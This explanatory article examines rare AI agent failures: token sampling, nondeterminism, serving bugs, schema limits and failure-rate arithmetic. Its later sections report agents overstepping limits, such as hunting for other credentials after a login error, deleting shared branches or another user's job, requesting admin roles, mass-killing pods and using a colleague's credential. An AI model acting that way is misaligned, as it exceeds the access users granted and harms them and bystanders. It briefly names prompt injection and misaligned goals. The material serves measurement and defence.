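# Rare failures of AI agents at scale: how bad tool calls and over-broad queries arise without an attacker, and how their rates are measured and bounded

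## What counts as a rare agent failure, and why volume matters

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it reads a situation, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until the task is finished. Programmers were the first to use agents in large numbers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls on the company's public API, while customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. An error that would only produce a wrong sentence in a chatbot can make an agent delete a file or pay the wrong customer.

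Such errors can occur without an attacker. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a filing to the US standards agency NIST, reports on tests of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, often produced different outcomes from one run to the next. The filing gives the example of an airline's service agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two.

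### From sampled text to action

The variation starts with how a language model produces text, one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, as a University of New Mexico guide explains, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software then samples one of them. The machine-learning author Raschka treats this selection as a separate procedure, called decoding. The software adds the selected token to the text, and the step repeats. If the wrong digit of an order number has a probability of 0.01 percent at some step, plain sampling will select it about once in 10,000 times.

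Some of the text an agent's model writes is a tool call, a structured request that software executes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools with their arguments. The model may then call the tool "shell", giving as arguments a command that prints the file README.md and the folder in which to run it. The software runs the command, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call, and it may repeat hundreds of times before then.

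Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software executes the model's requests, and an operator can make that software check a request, refuse it or ask a person. If the operator has added no such check, the software will execute a bad request caused by an unlucky token.

### Bad tool calls and over-broad queries

A tool call is bad if it is malformed, uses the wrong tool, has the wrong arguments or acts on the wrong target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, gives an example from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The call was well formed and used the right tool, but the job could have belonged to somebody else.

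An over-broad query or action reads, changes or gains access to more than the task needs, even if it completes the task. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank customer who asks an agent to "check my balance". The agent needs only one call, for the current account balance, but it may also fetch the transaction history, savings details and card information. The customer still gets the right answer, so a test that scores only the answer records a success.

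The same thing happens when agents change data. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) points out that a tool that edits one record and a tool that edits the whole database may both complete a task. The security principle of least privilege, which gives a task the lowest level of authority it requires, favours the narrower tool. In a scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. A cautious agent deletes two junk files, but several of the products tested also deleted an old-looking file that held the only copy of the live system's credentials.

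Researchers define over-broad actions differently. Zhang and colleagues take the smallest set of tools that satisfies the literal words of the request and count every other tool as excess. They distinguish this strict scope from what the user would have liked and from what a company's policy permits, and they do not claim that every excess call does harm. Qu and colleagues count an action if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read from a listed sensitive location. An unnecessary read of a harmless record is therefore a failure only under the first definition. Two operators whose agents behave identically can publish very different rates if they use different definitions.

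Failures also need to be counted by severity. The Princeton University researchers note that agent failures range from wrongly formatted results to deleted production databases, and that a standard accuracy score counts them all equally. An operator who worries about damage needs at least the rate of harmful calls and the rate of irreversible ones.

### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

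- Overeager behaviour: the action serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve. An agent meets a login error, for instance, and searches configuration files for other credentials.
- Honest mistakes: the model misjudges the blast radius, meaning everything that a single call is able to affect. It treats a shared resource as a test copy, or somebody else's branch of the code as its own.
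- Prompt injection: an attacker has planted instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and they divert the agent from the user's task.
- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not then see this in practice, though it evaluated every model for it.

What follows covers overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, which are harder to separate than the list suggests. Anthropic's log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction. The company files the case under overeagerness, although a misreading is also a mistake. Prompt injection is easier to distinguish because it leaves foreign instructions in the text that the model read. Failure rates from ordinary traffic also don't predict rates under attack, because an attacker can look for inputs that work and send them again. Jones, Tong and colleagues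 (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model.

Faults in the software around the model can also produce bad calls, and in a log these may look like the model's own mistakes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded its models' responses in 2025. One was a server misconfiguration that caused errors during token generation, according to InfoQ (2025); another was a routing error that affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The next spring users again complained of worse results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products and said the layer that serves the model was unaffected. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*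 reported that one of these changes contained a coding error that wiped the record of the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, and users noticed forgetfulness and strange tool choices.

None of these accounts includes a count of harmful tool calls, but they show that one faulty release can degrade a large share of traffic at once. Engineers call failures that share one origin common-cause failures, and they matter for the arithmetic below.

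### Ten harmful calls a day

All the calculations use an invented service that handles 50,000 tasks a day with 20 tool calls per task, or 1,000,000 calls a day. One call in 100,000 does harm, and one harmful call in 100 is irreversible.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities, and it can't be interpreted without its unit. The example service has a rate of one harmful call per 100,000 calls, which is equivalent to about one per 5,000 tasks because each task involves 20 calls.

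Write *p* for the chance that a call does harm and *N* for the number of calls. The expected number of harmful calls is

*pN* = 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 per day.

One in a hundred of those is irreversible, which means one every ten days on average, or 36 or 37 a year. This formula holds whether or not the failures are related to each other. A service could average ten harmful calls a day by having about ten every day, or by having none for 29 days and 300 on the thirtieth.

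The chance of seeing at least one harmful call takes a second formula. A single call passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*. If the calls are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others, all *N* of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the operator tests the agent on 3,000 calls before release. The chance of seeing at least one harmful call is 1 − 0.99999^3,000, or about 3 percent. About 97 out of a hundred operators who ran this test would see no harmful call, and each would still have to expect ten on the first full day of traffic.

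| Calls | Equivalent in the example service | Expected harmful calls | Chance of at least one | Expected irreversible calls | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | test before release | 0.03 | 3% | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 2.4 hours of traffic | 1 | 63% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | one day | 10 | over 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10,000,000 | ten days | 100 | practically 100% | 1 | 63% |

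As the last row shows, "one every ten days" is an average. If failures are independent, 37 percent of ten-day periods would contain no irreversible call, so ten days without one is weak evidence that the problem has gone away. If failures share a common cause, the chances in the table no longer hold, though the expected numbers do.

The gap between the number of queries in testing and in deployment is often wider than in the example. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

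The invented share of errors that are irreversible, one in 100, can be roughly compared with real data. Anthropic examined a random sample of 998,481 real tool calls, about one day's traffic for the example service, and its own model judged 0.8 percent of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That figure covers all actions, harmful or not, so it supports one in 100 only if errors fall on irreversible actions about as often as on others. A service that mostly sends payments would have to assume a far higher share.

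The example's harmful rate of one in 100,000 has no comparable evidence behind it, but it is not pessimistic. In March 2026 the Princeton University researchers wrote that autonomous work in critical domains would likely need a reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and that no agent at the time came close. Their measure also counts harmless failures, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, an operator who has not measured an agent's harmful rate has little reason to assume it is lower than the example's.

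### Two services with the same average

A single figure for *p* averages over very different situations. The input to a call is everything the model reads before making it, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Some inputs are easy, and others make a particular mistake more likely. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of an input as the chance that an output sampled for that input shows a given behaviour. They estimate it by sampling many outputs for the same input and counting how many show the behaviour. They found many inputs with a probability above zero but below 1 percent. Most of their inputs were attempts to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, but the definition also applies to tool calls if someone can label each call as a failure or not.

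The overall failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

*p* = Σ *f*(*x*) · *p*(*x*),

where *f*(*x*) is the share of traffic with input *x* and *p*(*x*) its elicitation probability. Very different services can arrive at the same *p*. In one version of the example service, every input fails once in 100,000 attempts. In another, one input in 100,000 fails every time and the rest never do; perhaps the account number begins with a zero, and the model always drops it. Both versions produce ten harmful calls a day.

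A test can be much more likely to detect failures spread evenly across inputs than failures concentrated in a few. Suppose a team collects 500 different inputs from real traffic and runs each 200 times, for 100,000 runs in total. If the failures are spread evenly, the team has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one. If they are concentrated, the team will see one only if its 500 inputs include one that triggers the failure, and the chance of that is 0.5 percent. Running the other inputs more times doesn't improve that chance. If the team instead runs 100,000 different inputs once each, its chance is 63 percent in both cases.

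New inputs are at least as useful as repeated ones for finding unknown failures, and sometimes a hundred times more useful. Once a failure has turned up, repeating the input shows whether the failure is rare for that input or happens every time.

Real services lie between the two extremes. For a set of *n* inputs with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, each answered once, Jones and colleagues calculate the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure, as

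1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

When the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the formula above. In the paper's experiments, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single input had a high elicitation probability, so an operator who has fixed every reliably failing input may still see harmful calls at a low but steady rate.

Consistent and unpredictable failures also need different repairs. The Princeton University researchers compare two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and one that fails on different tasks each run. They think targeted fixes could help the first, but consider the second unfit for reliable deployment. Calling the second unfit is fair if it fails often, but too strict if it makes one harmful call in 100,000, because an operator can still limit the damage any single call can do. In the dropped-zero version, a check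 on account numbers would end the problem. Until someone adds that check, the error affects the same few customers every time, and retrying only repeats it.

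## Why the same model sometimes makes a bad tool call

Suppose the example service's log shows a $40 refund to customer 4817, but customer 4871 had asked for it. The call is well formed, and the agent has handled thousands of similar refunds correctly. The swapped digits could come from an unlucky sample, rounding in the server's arithmetic, a fault in the software that runs the model, something in the text the model read, or an attempt to work around an earlier tool error. The log line looks the same in all five cases, but the fixes differ, so an operator needs more evidence to find the cause.

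### An unlucky token

Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how often sampling selects an unlikely token. At temperature *T*, the software raises the probability of each token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*).

A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely to be chosen, and a temperature above 1 does the opposite. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. With top-p, the software samples only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic.

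Suppose the model has written "48" and the last two digits form a single token. With invented probabilities, the settings have these effects:

| Setting | "71" (correct) | "17" | "77" | "11" | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 98.5% | 1.2% | 0.24% | 0.06% | 1.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.985% | 0.015% | 0.0006% | 0.00004% | 0.015% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 92.7% | 4.9% | 1.7% | 0.7% | 7.3% |
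| Temperature 1, top-p 0.99 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0 | 0 | 1.2% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature makes a wrong number about a hundred times rarer. A top-p of 0.99 hardly helps, because the probability of "71" is below that threshold, so the software keeps "17" as well.

Once the software has added "17" to the text, the model can't delete it. The model then produces the amount and the end of the call from a text that names customer 4817, and each of those later tokens may have a probability close to 100 percent. One unlikely token is therefore enough to make an otherwise correct call name the wrong customer.

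A lower temperature helps only if the correct token is already the most probable. Suppose the correct token is "71", but something in the input leads the model to give it a probability of 40 percent and "17" a probability of 60 percent. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the error rate from 60 to 69 percent, and lowering it to zero raises the error rate to 100 percent. Some providers also fix the decoding settings. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, by Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, traces many anomalous benchmark scores to misused decoding settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when a model reasons before answering.

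### Variation at temperature zero

Identical inputs often lead to different calls even at temperature zero, which removes the random draw. A model's token probabilities depend on a great many sums. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

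The order changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. Batches are larger when the server is busier, and the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. The same batch would give the same result, but users can't control how many other people are sending requests.

In September 2025 the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers switched to arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate test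 on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 after some optimisation.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they can change the selected token only when two candidates are almost tied. The model gave "71" a probability of 98.5 percent, so rounding at that token is very unlikely to explain the wrong refund. Rounding would be a more plausible explanation if both customer numbers appeared in the conversation and the model gave them nearly equal probabilities. It could also have changed an earlier token where two candidates were almost tied, perhaps in the model's reasoning, and so changed the text that followed.

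For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but the agents still gave inconsistent results. Reasoning models kept their providers' default settings, so part of the variation may come from ordinary sampling. Removing all the variation would make errors easier to reproduce but would not correct them.

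### Faults in the software that serves the model

Anthropic's postmortem of its three bugs in 2025 shows that a software fault can closely resemble random failure. One of the bugs, a routing error, sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August with 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4 and spread after a routine change on 29 August. Follow-up requests tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud platform the affected share peaked at 0.18 percent of requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004 percent.

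Another bug gave high probabilities to tokens that hardly ever fit, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The most elusive bug, in the compiler (the program that translates the model's code for the chip), sometimes excluded the most probable token. If that had happened at the customer number in the table, "17" would have become the most likely ending, with a probability of 80 percent. Whether the compiler bug appeared depended on batch size and even on the use of debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

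Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 model so that other companies can run it, and it has counted the invalid tool calls that each of them produces. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each provider and checks whether the resulting tool calls fit their schemas. A schema is a formal description of the arguments that a tool accepts, with their names, types and permitted ranges. These are some of the results of 15 November 2025 for two versions of the model:

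| Provider or software | K2 Thinking: calls | Invalid | K2 0905: calls | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (official) | 1,958 | 0 | 1,274 | 0 |
| SiliconFlow | 2,119 | 22 (1.0%) | 1,305 | 3 (0.2%) |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 271 (13.1%) | 1,365 | 0 |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 272 (12.8%) | 1,325 | 318 (24.0%) |
| Together | 1,893 | 291 (15.4%) | 1,266 | 355 (28.0%) |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 620 (17.0%) | 1,271 | 42 (3.3%) |

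DeepInfra had no invalid calls with one version and 271 with the other, so an operator should repeat the check after every change of model. Chutes made nearly twice as many calls as the official service on the same requests to K2 Thinking, and checking only the format would miss most of that difference. Moonshot sells the official service and designed the test, so it has an interest in the result.

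vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer's account of working on this open-source software for running models, makes the comparison more credible. It starts from an even worse result, with 218 valid calls from the 4,000 requests, against nearly 1,300 from the official service. Most of the failures disappeared when the developer assembled the model's input by hand, bypassing one layer of the software. That layer had dropped a setting, so the input lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. The software also inserted stray code into the input wherever an earlier message was empty, and discarded usable calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual format. Repairs raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. More than 300 calls were still invalid, some of them to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available.

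Software can also damage a call after the model has written it. A parser extracts the call from the model's text, and the software company Red Hat lists several ways this step can fail without an error message. If the parser expects a field named "arguments" and the model wrote "parameters", the tool may run with empty or wrong values. If the parser doesn't separate the call from the reasoning before it, the parser may take values from the reasoning. In the refund case, the model might have considered customer 4817, rejected that number and written 4871 in the call, and the parser could still have passed on 4817. An operator can check for this only if the log keeps both the model's raw output and the executed call.

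### Missing or misleading context

A model that runs without error can still make a bad tool call if it lacks the information it needs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites an experiment in which models given ambiguous instructions tended to invent plausible values for missing arguments instead of asking the user. The experimenters attributed this to models being trained to continue text, since a plausible value continues a half-written call better than a question does.

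*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 256 conversations of four tasks each, modelled on real user logs. Some tasks left out necessary information, and the right response was to ask for it. GPT-5 responded correctly in 32 percent of these tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 in 42 percent, and the best of the leading models in 52 percent. The models frequently made a tool call instead of asking. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

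A model may also make a bad tool call because the information it needs is far back in the conversation. When a task depended on something more than two turns earlier, no model tested reached 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy also fell as conversations went on. GPT-4o, for example, solved 73 percent of first tasks and 46 percent of fourth tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest that old messages dilute the model's attention to the current task, and that a model that has just used a tool tends to use one again. In a long customer-service session, a number from an earlier ticket can therefore end up in a later refund.

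Similar names create a related risk. In Anthropic's incident log, the agent that tried to delete the job with the closest name had inferred an identifier that nobody had given it. An agent can also confuse two tools that accept the same arguments. When Rabanser and colleagues rephrased users' instructions without changing their meaning, many models performed noticeably worse.

To test for a context problem, an operator can search the exact input for the wrong value. If 4817 appears in another customer's ticket, the model probably copied it from there. If neither 4817 nor the correct value, 4871, appears, the model probably made 4817 up. If only 4871 appears, an unlucky token or a serving fault is more likely. The search must cover the text that reached the model, because software may have shortened or altered the conversation first, as the coding error in Claude Code did.

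### Improvising after a tool error

A bad tool call sometimes follows from a failure in the previous call. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle failed calls, separates errors that originate in the model from errors in its environment, such as an unreliable interface. Both can contribute to the same bad call. Suppose an agent is refunding customer 4871, and the lookup times out or wrongly returns "not found". The agent can report the problem, try again, or assume the number was a typo and look up 4817, which exists. If it assumes a typo, the refund goes to the wrong person, and the failed lookup appears in the log just before the refund. An agent may also get around an error by using access it was not supposed to have, which is a problem of excessive scope.

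It isn't clear how often agents improvise badly. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool faults with a probability of 20 percent, and most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. But their measure compares success rates with and without the faults, so an agent that reached the right result by an unauthorised route would count as robust. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks, found that for most models more tool errors were associated with fewer completed tasks, most clearly for GPT-5. Difficult tasks may cause both the errors and the failures, so the correlation doesn't show that one led to the other.

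### What a schema can and can't prevent

Moonshot advises other providers to prevent invalid calls with constrained decoding, in which software permits only tokens that fit the schema. Suppose the refund tool requires a customer number of exactly four digits and an amount between 0 and 500. Constrained decoding then works as follows:

1. The software converts the schema into rules about which characters may come next at each point in the call.
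2. Before each token, the model assigns probabilities to its whole vocabulary as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It samples one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the call and repeats the procedure until the call is complete.

Constraining the model's output removes whole classes of error. In a *forum thread* about the provider Groq, a user posted a failed Kimi K2 call with a doubled opening marker, a stray Spanish word and a function named "check_check_availability". A correct constraint would have prevented all three errors. According to vLLM, Moonshot's own service uses such a constraint to prevent calls to tools that the current request doesn't offer.

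The rules accept any four-digit number, including the wrong customer's. Suppose that after "48" the model gives "71" a probability of 96 percent, "17" 2 percent, and tokens that are not digits another 2 percent. The software removes the non-digits and rescales, leaving "71" with 97.96 percent and "17" with 2.04 percent. This prevents malformed calls but makes a refund to the wrong customer slightly more likely. The change can do more harm than good, because the tool would have rejected a malformed call but executes a well-formed one. A required field can also cause errors, because a model that starts a refund without having the customer number must still write four digits.

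Checking the finished call has the same limit. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example of a banking tool, software checks the arguments against the schema before the ledger runs and returns an error for the agent to correct. If the agent replaces a letter with a digit, the call passes the check whether or not the digit is right. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar limit. A list of tools and schemas is enough to detect invented tools, missing arguments and wrong types, but not arguments meant for one tool that happen to fit another.

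### Which errors benchmarks find

Wrong values are common enough in tests to make this limit important. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 open-weight models on 750 examples each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. Four of the models produced these results, in percent of examples:

| Model | Correct | Wrong value | Wrong type | Syntax error | Missing argument | Invented name | Unnecessary call |
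|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| watt-tool-70B | 91.2 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.5 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 85.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Half of watt-tool-70B's errors are wrong values or unnecessary calls. A perfect constraint on format would not fix these, nor would it turn all the other errors into correct calls, since a value of the right type can still be wrong.

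Yeats and colleagues also tried to detect errors by applying a small classifier, called a probe, to the model's internal activations. For the 70-billion-parameter models, a probe that caught 90 percent of the bad calls also flagged about 34 percent of the good ones. In the example service, that would mean about 340,000 false alarms a day.

Stronger models make a different mix of errors. In tests by Yu and colleagues, 1.3 percent of GPT-5's errors were wrong argument types, 6.5 percent were wrong values, 10.8 percent were invented arguments and 31.7 percent were redundant calls. These are shares of errors, not of calls, so they can't be compared with the table. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to meaning. But *AgentEscapeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when given unfamiliar tools, omitted required arguments 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level.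 Format errors may be rare only when the tools resemble those a model has seen in training.

Rabanser and colleagues checked agents on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks for unauthorised changes, missing identity checks, circumvented policies and incorrect transactions. Incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation. These benchmarks are too small to measure a rate as low as the example service's, but operators can use them to learn which kinds of error to look for.

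### Replaying the call

An operator who has the exact input can test the possible causes directly:

1. Save the full text that reached the model, the tool definitions, the model version, the provider, the sampling settings and the raw output.
2. Compare the raw output with the executed call. If they differ, the fault lies in the parser or in other software after the model.
3. Send the same input many times with the same settings, recording the calls without executing them, and count how often the error returns.
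4. Change one factor, repeat the same number of runs and compare the counts.

For the wrong refund, the operator might obtain the following invented results:

| Change | Wrong numbers in 2,000 runs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | The input triggers the error in about 1.5% of runs |
| Same model at another provider | 27 | No sign of a serving fault |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0 | The correct number is the most probable |
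| Failed lookup replaced by a successful one | 29 | The earlier tool error made no visible difference |
| Another customer's ticket removed | 1 | The ticket made 4817 more likely |

Chance alone can make two counts of about 30 differ by up to 15 or so, so 27 and 29 are not evidence of an effect, while 0 and 1 clearly are. The ticket and the temperature both matter, because the ticket makes the wrong number more likely and sampling occasionally selects it. Removing the ticket is the better fix, because lowering the temperature would cause more failures in a conversation where the wrong number is the most likely choice.

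A comparison between providers needs a baseline, because even repeated runs of the same service differ. When Moonshot ran its official service for K2 Thinking repeatedly and scored how well the runs agreed on when to call a tool, the average was 76 percent. It therefore accepts any provider that scores above 73 percent. The testing tool EvalScope automates this check by sending 2,000 of Moonshot's requests to a provider and comparing the resulting tool calls with the official ones.

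Replaying the call may not reproduce the error. If the input fails once in 10,000 attempts, 2,000 replays have an 82 percent chance of producing no errors, so the original error could still have come from unlucky sampling. It could also have come from a serving fault that the provider has since fixed, or from one that appears only under heavy load. The operator can then check other calls from the same hour, server and software release. Several unrelated errors close together would suggest a shared fault, while a single bad call among thousands of good ones would be consistent with unlucky sampling.

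## Why agents ask for more data or power than a task needs

An over-broad query seldom leads to a complaint, because the customer still gets a correct answer. The operator notices the excess only if someone compares what the agent took with what the task required. A refund sent to the wrong person is easier to catch, because the customer who was owed the money will complain and the operator can then trace the bad call.

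### A request for one customer's recent orders

Suppose customer 4871 asks an online shop's agent for a list of recent orders. The shop keeps 1,200,000 orders in a database table with 30 columns, including the delivery address, the phone number, the last four digits of the card and a fraud score. Customer 4871 placed three orders in the past 30 days. The agent writes its query in SQL, the standard language for databases. A narrow query would be:

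```sql
SELECT order_id, order_date, status, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 4871
  AND order_date >= '2026-09-07';
```

SELECT lists the columns, and WHERE sets the conditions that a row must meet. The result is three rows of four values each. If the agent leaves out the conditions, the database returns every order in the table:

```sql
SELECT order_id, customer_id, order_date, status, total
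FROM orders;
```

The agent can still pick out the right three orders, and probably will on a test database of 50 orders. In live use, the result would be 24 million tokens long, at roughly 20 tokens a row. The software would have to cut it off, perhaps before it reached the customer's orders, and the query could slow the database for everyone else. The rows that reach the model would also contain other people's purchases and customer numbers, and as in the refund case, one of those numbers can end up in a later call.

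An asterisk in place of the column names requests all 30 columns:

```sql
SELECT *
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 4871
  AND order_date >= '2026-09-07';
```

The extra columns add a few hundred tokens and don't change the answer, so a test that checks only the answer would still pass. But the address, card digits and fraud score are now in the model's input, and probably in the logs. If a developer later adds a column for dates of birth, the same query will fetch those too.

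A join combines rows from two tables. Here the agent adds payment details, but it matches the payments to the customer instead of to the order:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id, o.order_date, o.status, o.total, p.paid_on, p.amount
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.customer_id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.customer_id = 4871
  AND o.order_date >= '2026-09-07';
```

Customer 4871 has made 40 payments, one per order, and the database pairs each of the three recent orders with all 40 payments. The result exposes 37 payments for older orders. If the recent orders came to $150 and the agent adds up the column of totals, it will report $6,000.

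| Query | Rows | Values returned | Multiple of the minimum | Would a test of the answer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 12 | 1 | Nothing to notice |
| No row filter | 1,200,000 | 6,000,000 | 500,000 | Not on a small test database |
| All columns | 3 | 90 | 7.5 | No |
| Faulty join | 120 | 720 | 60 | Only if the test customer has several payments and the repeated rows affect the answer |

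### Cases from Anthropic

Agents also overreach when they change things. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a name pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The "cancel my job" request also didn't specify which job, and the agent chose the one with the most similar name. The same log includes the agent that searched for other credentials after a login error instead of reporting the problem.

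Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two more cases, in which an automatic classifier stopped the action before it ran. One agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Another agent, in a long session, tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

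Vague wording can't explain all five cases, because the billing request was specific. The cases also don't establish a rate, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions they came from.

### How often agents overreach in tests

Several research groups have measured overreach on harmless tasks. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the orders example. It tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could do the job, but the narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. An agent failed if it used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. One group of tasks involved databases, but the agents chose among ready-made tools, so the results don't give a rate of overreach in SQL that agents write themselves.

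*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 600 requests. For each request, the model had to choose one of 20 skills, each a written guide to a kind of task and the actions it allows. Qu and colleagues tested four coding agents on 500 scenarios like the folder clean-up, in about 7,500 runs. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up of 10,000 runs, used software to steer each agent towards the kinds of scenario that had already triggered overreach. In one of these scenarios, the task was only to migrate a database, but all four agents copied live production credentials into a file.

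In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) started from 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session off midway and had another model play the user and steer the session towards a situation where the agent could overreach. In one situation, the user only asked questions. In another, the system rejected the agent's own credential, but a nearby file contained a colleague's valid one.

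| Study | What counts as a failure | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, database tasks | Using a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | 1.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 67.5% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Li and colleagues, choice of skill | Choosing a more powerful skill than necessary, or none | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Qu and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents* | At least one unauthorised change or sensitive read | 0.2% (OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.7) | 27.7% (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6) |
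| Qu and colleagues, *SNARE* | The same, plus any unrequested new or deleted file | 4.8% (Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex) | 57.2% (OpenHands with GLM-5) |
| Lim and Neo, questions only | Changing files in reply to a question | 6% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 31% (Kimi K3) |
| Lim and Neo, colleague's credential | Using it | 1% | 6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

None of these figures is a base rate for ordinary traffic, because the researchers built or selected tasks that offer a chance to overreach. Even so, about seven in ten of Lim and Neo's continuations scored 1, the lowest score on a general overreach scale of 1 to 10. In some runs the agent never came across the colleague's credential, so their credential figure may be too low for agents that do find one.

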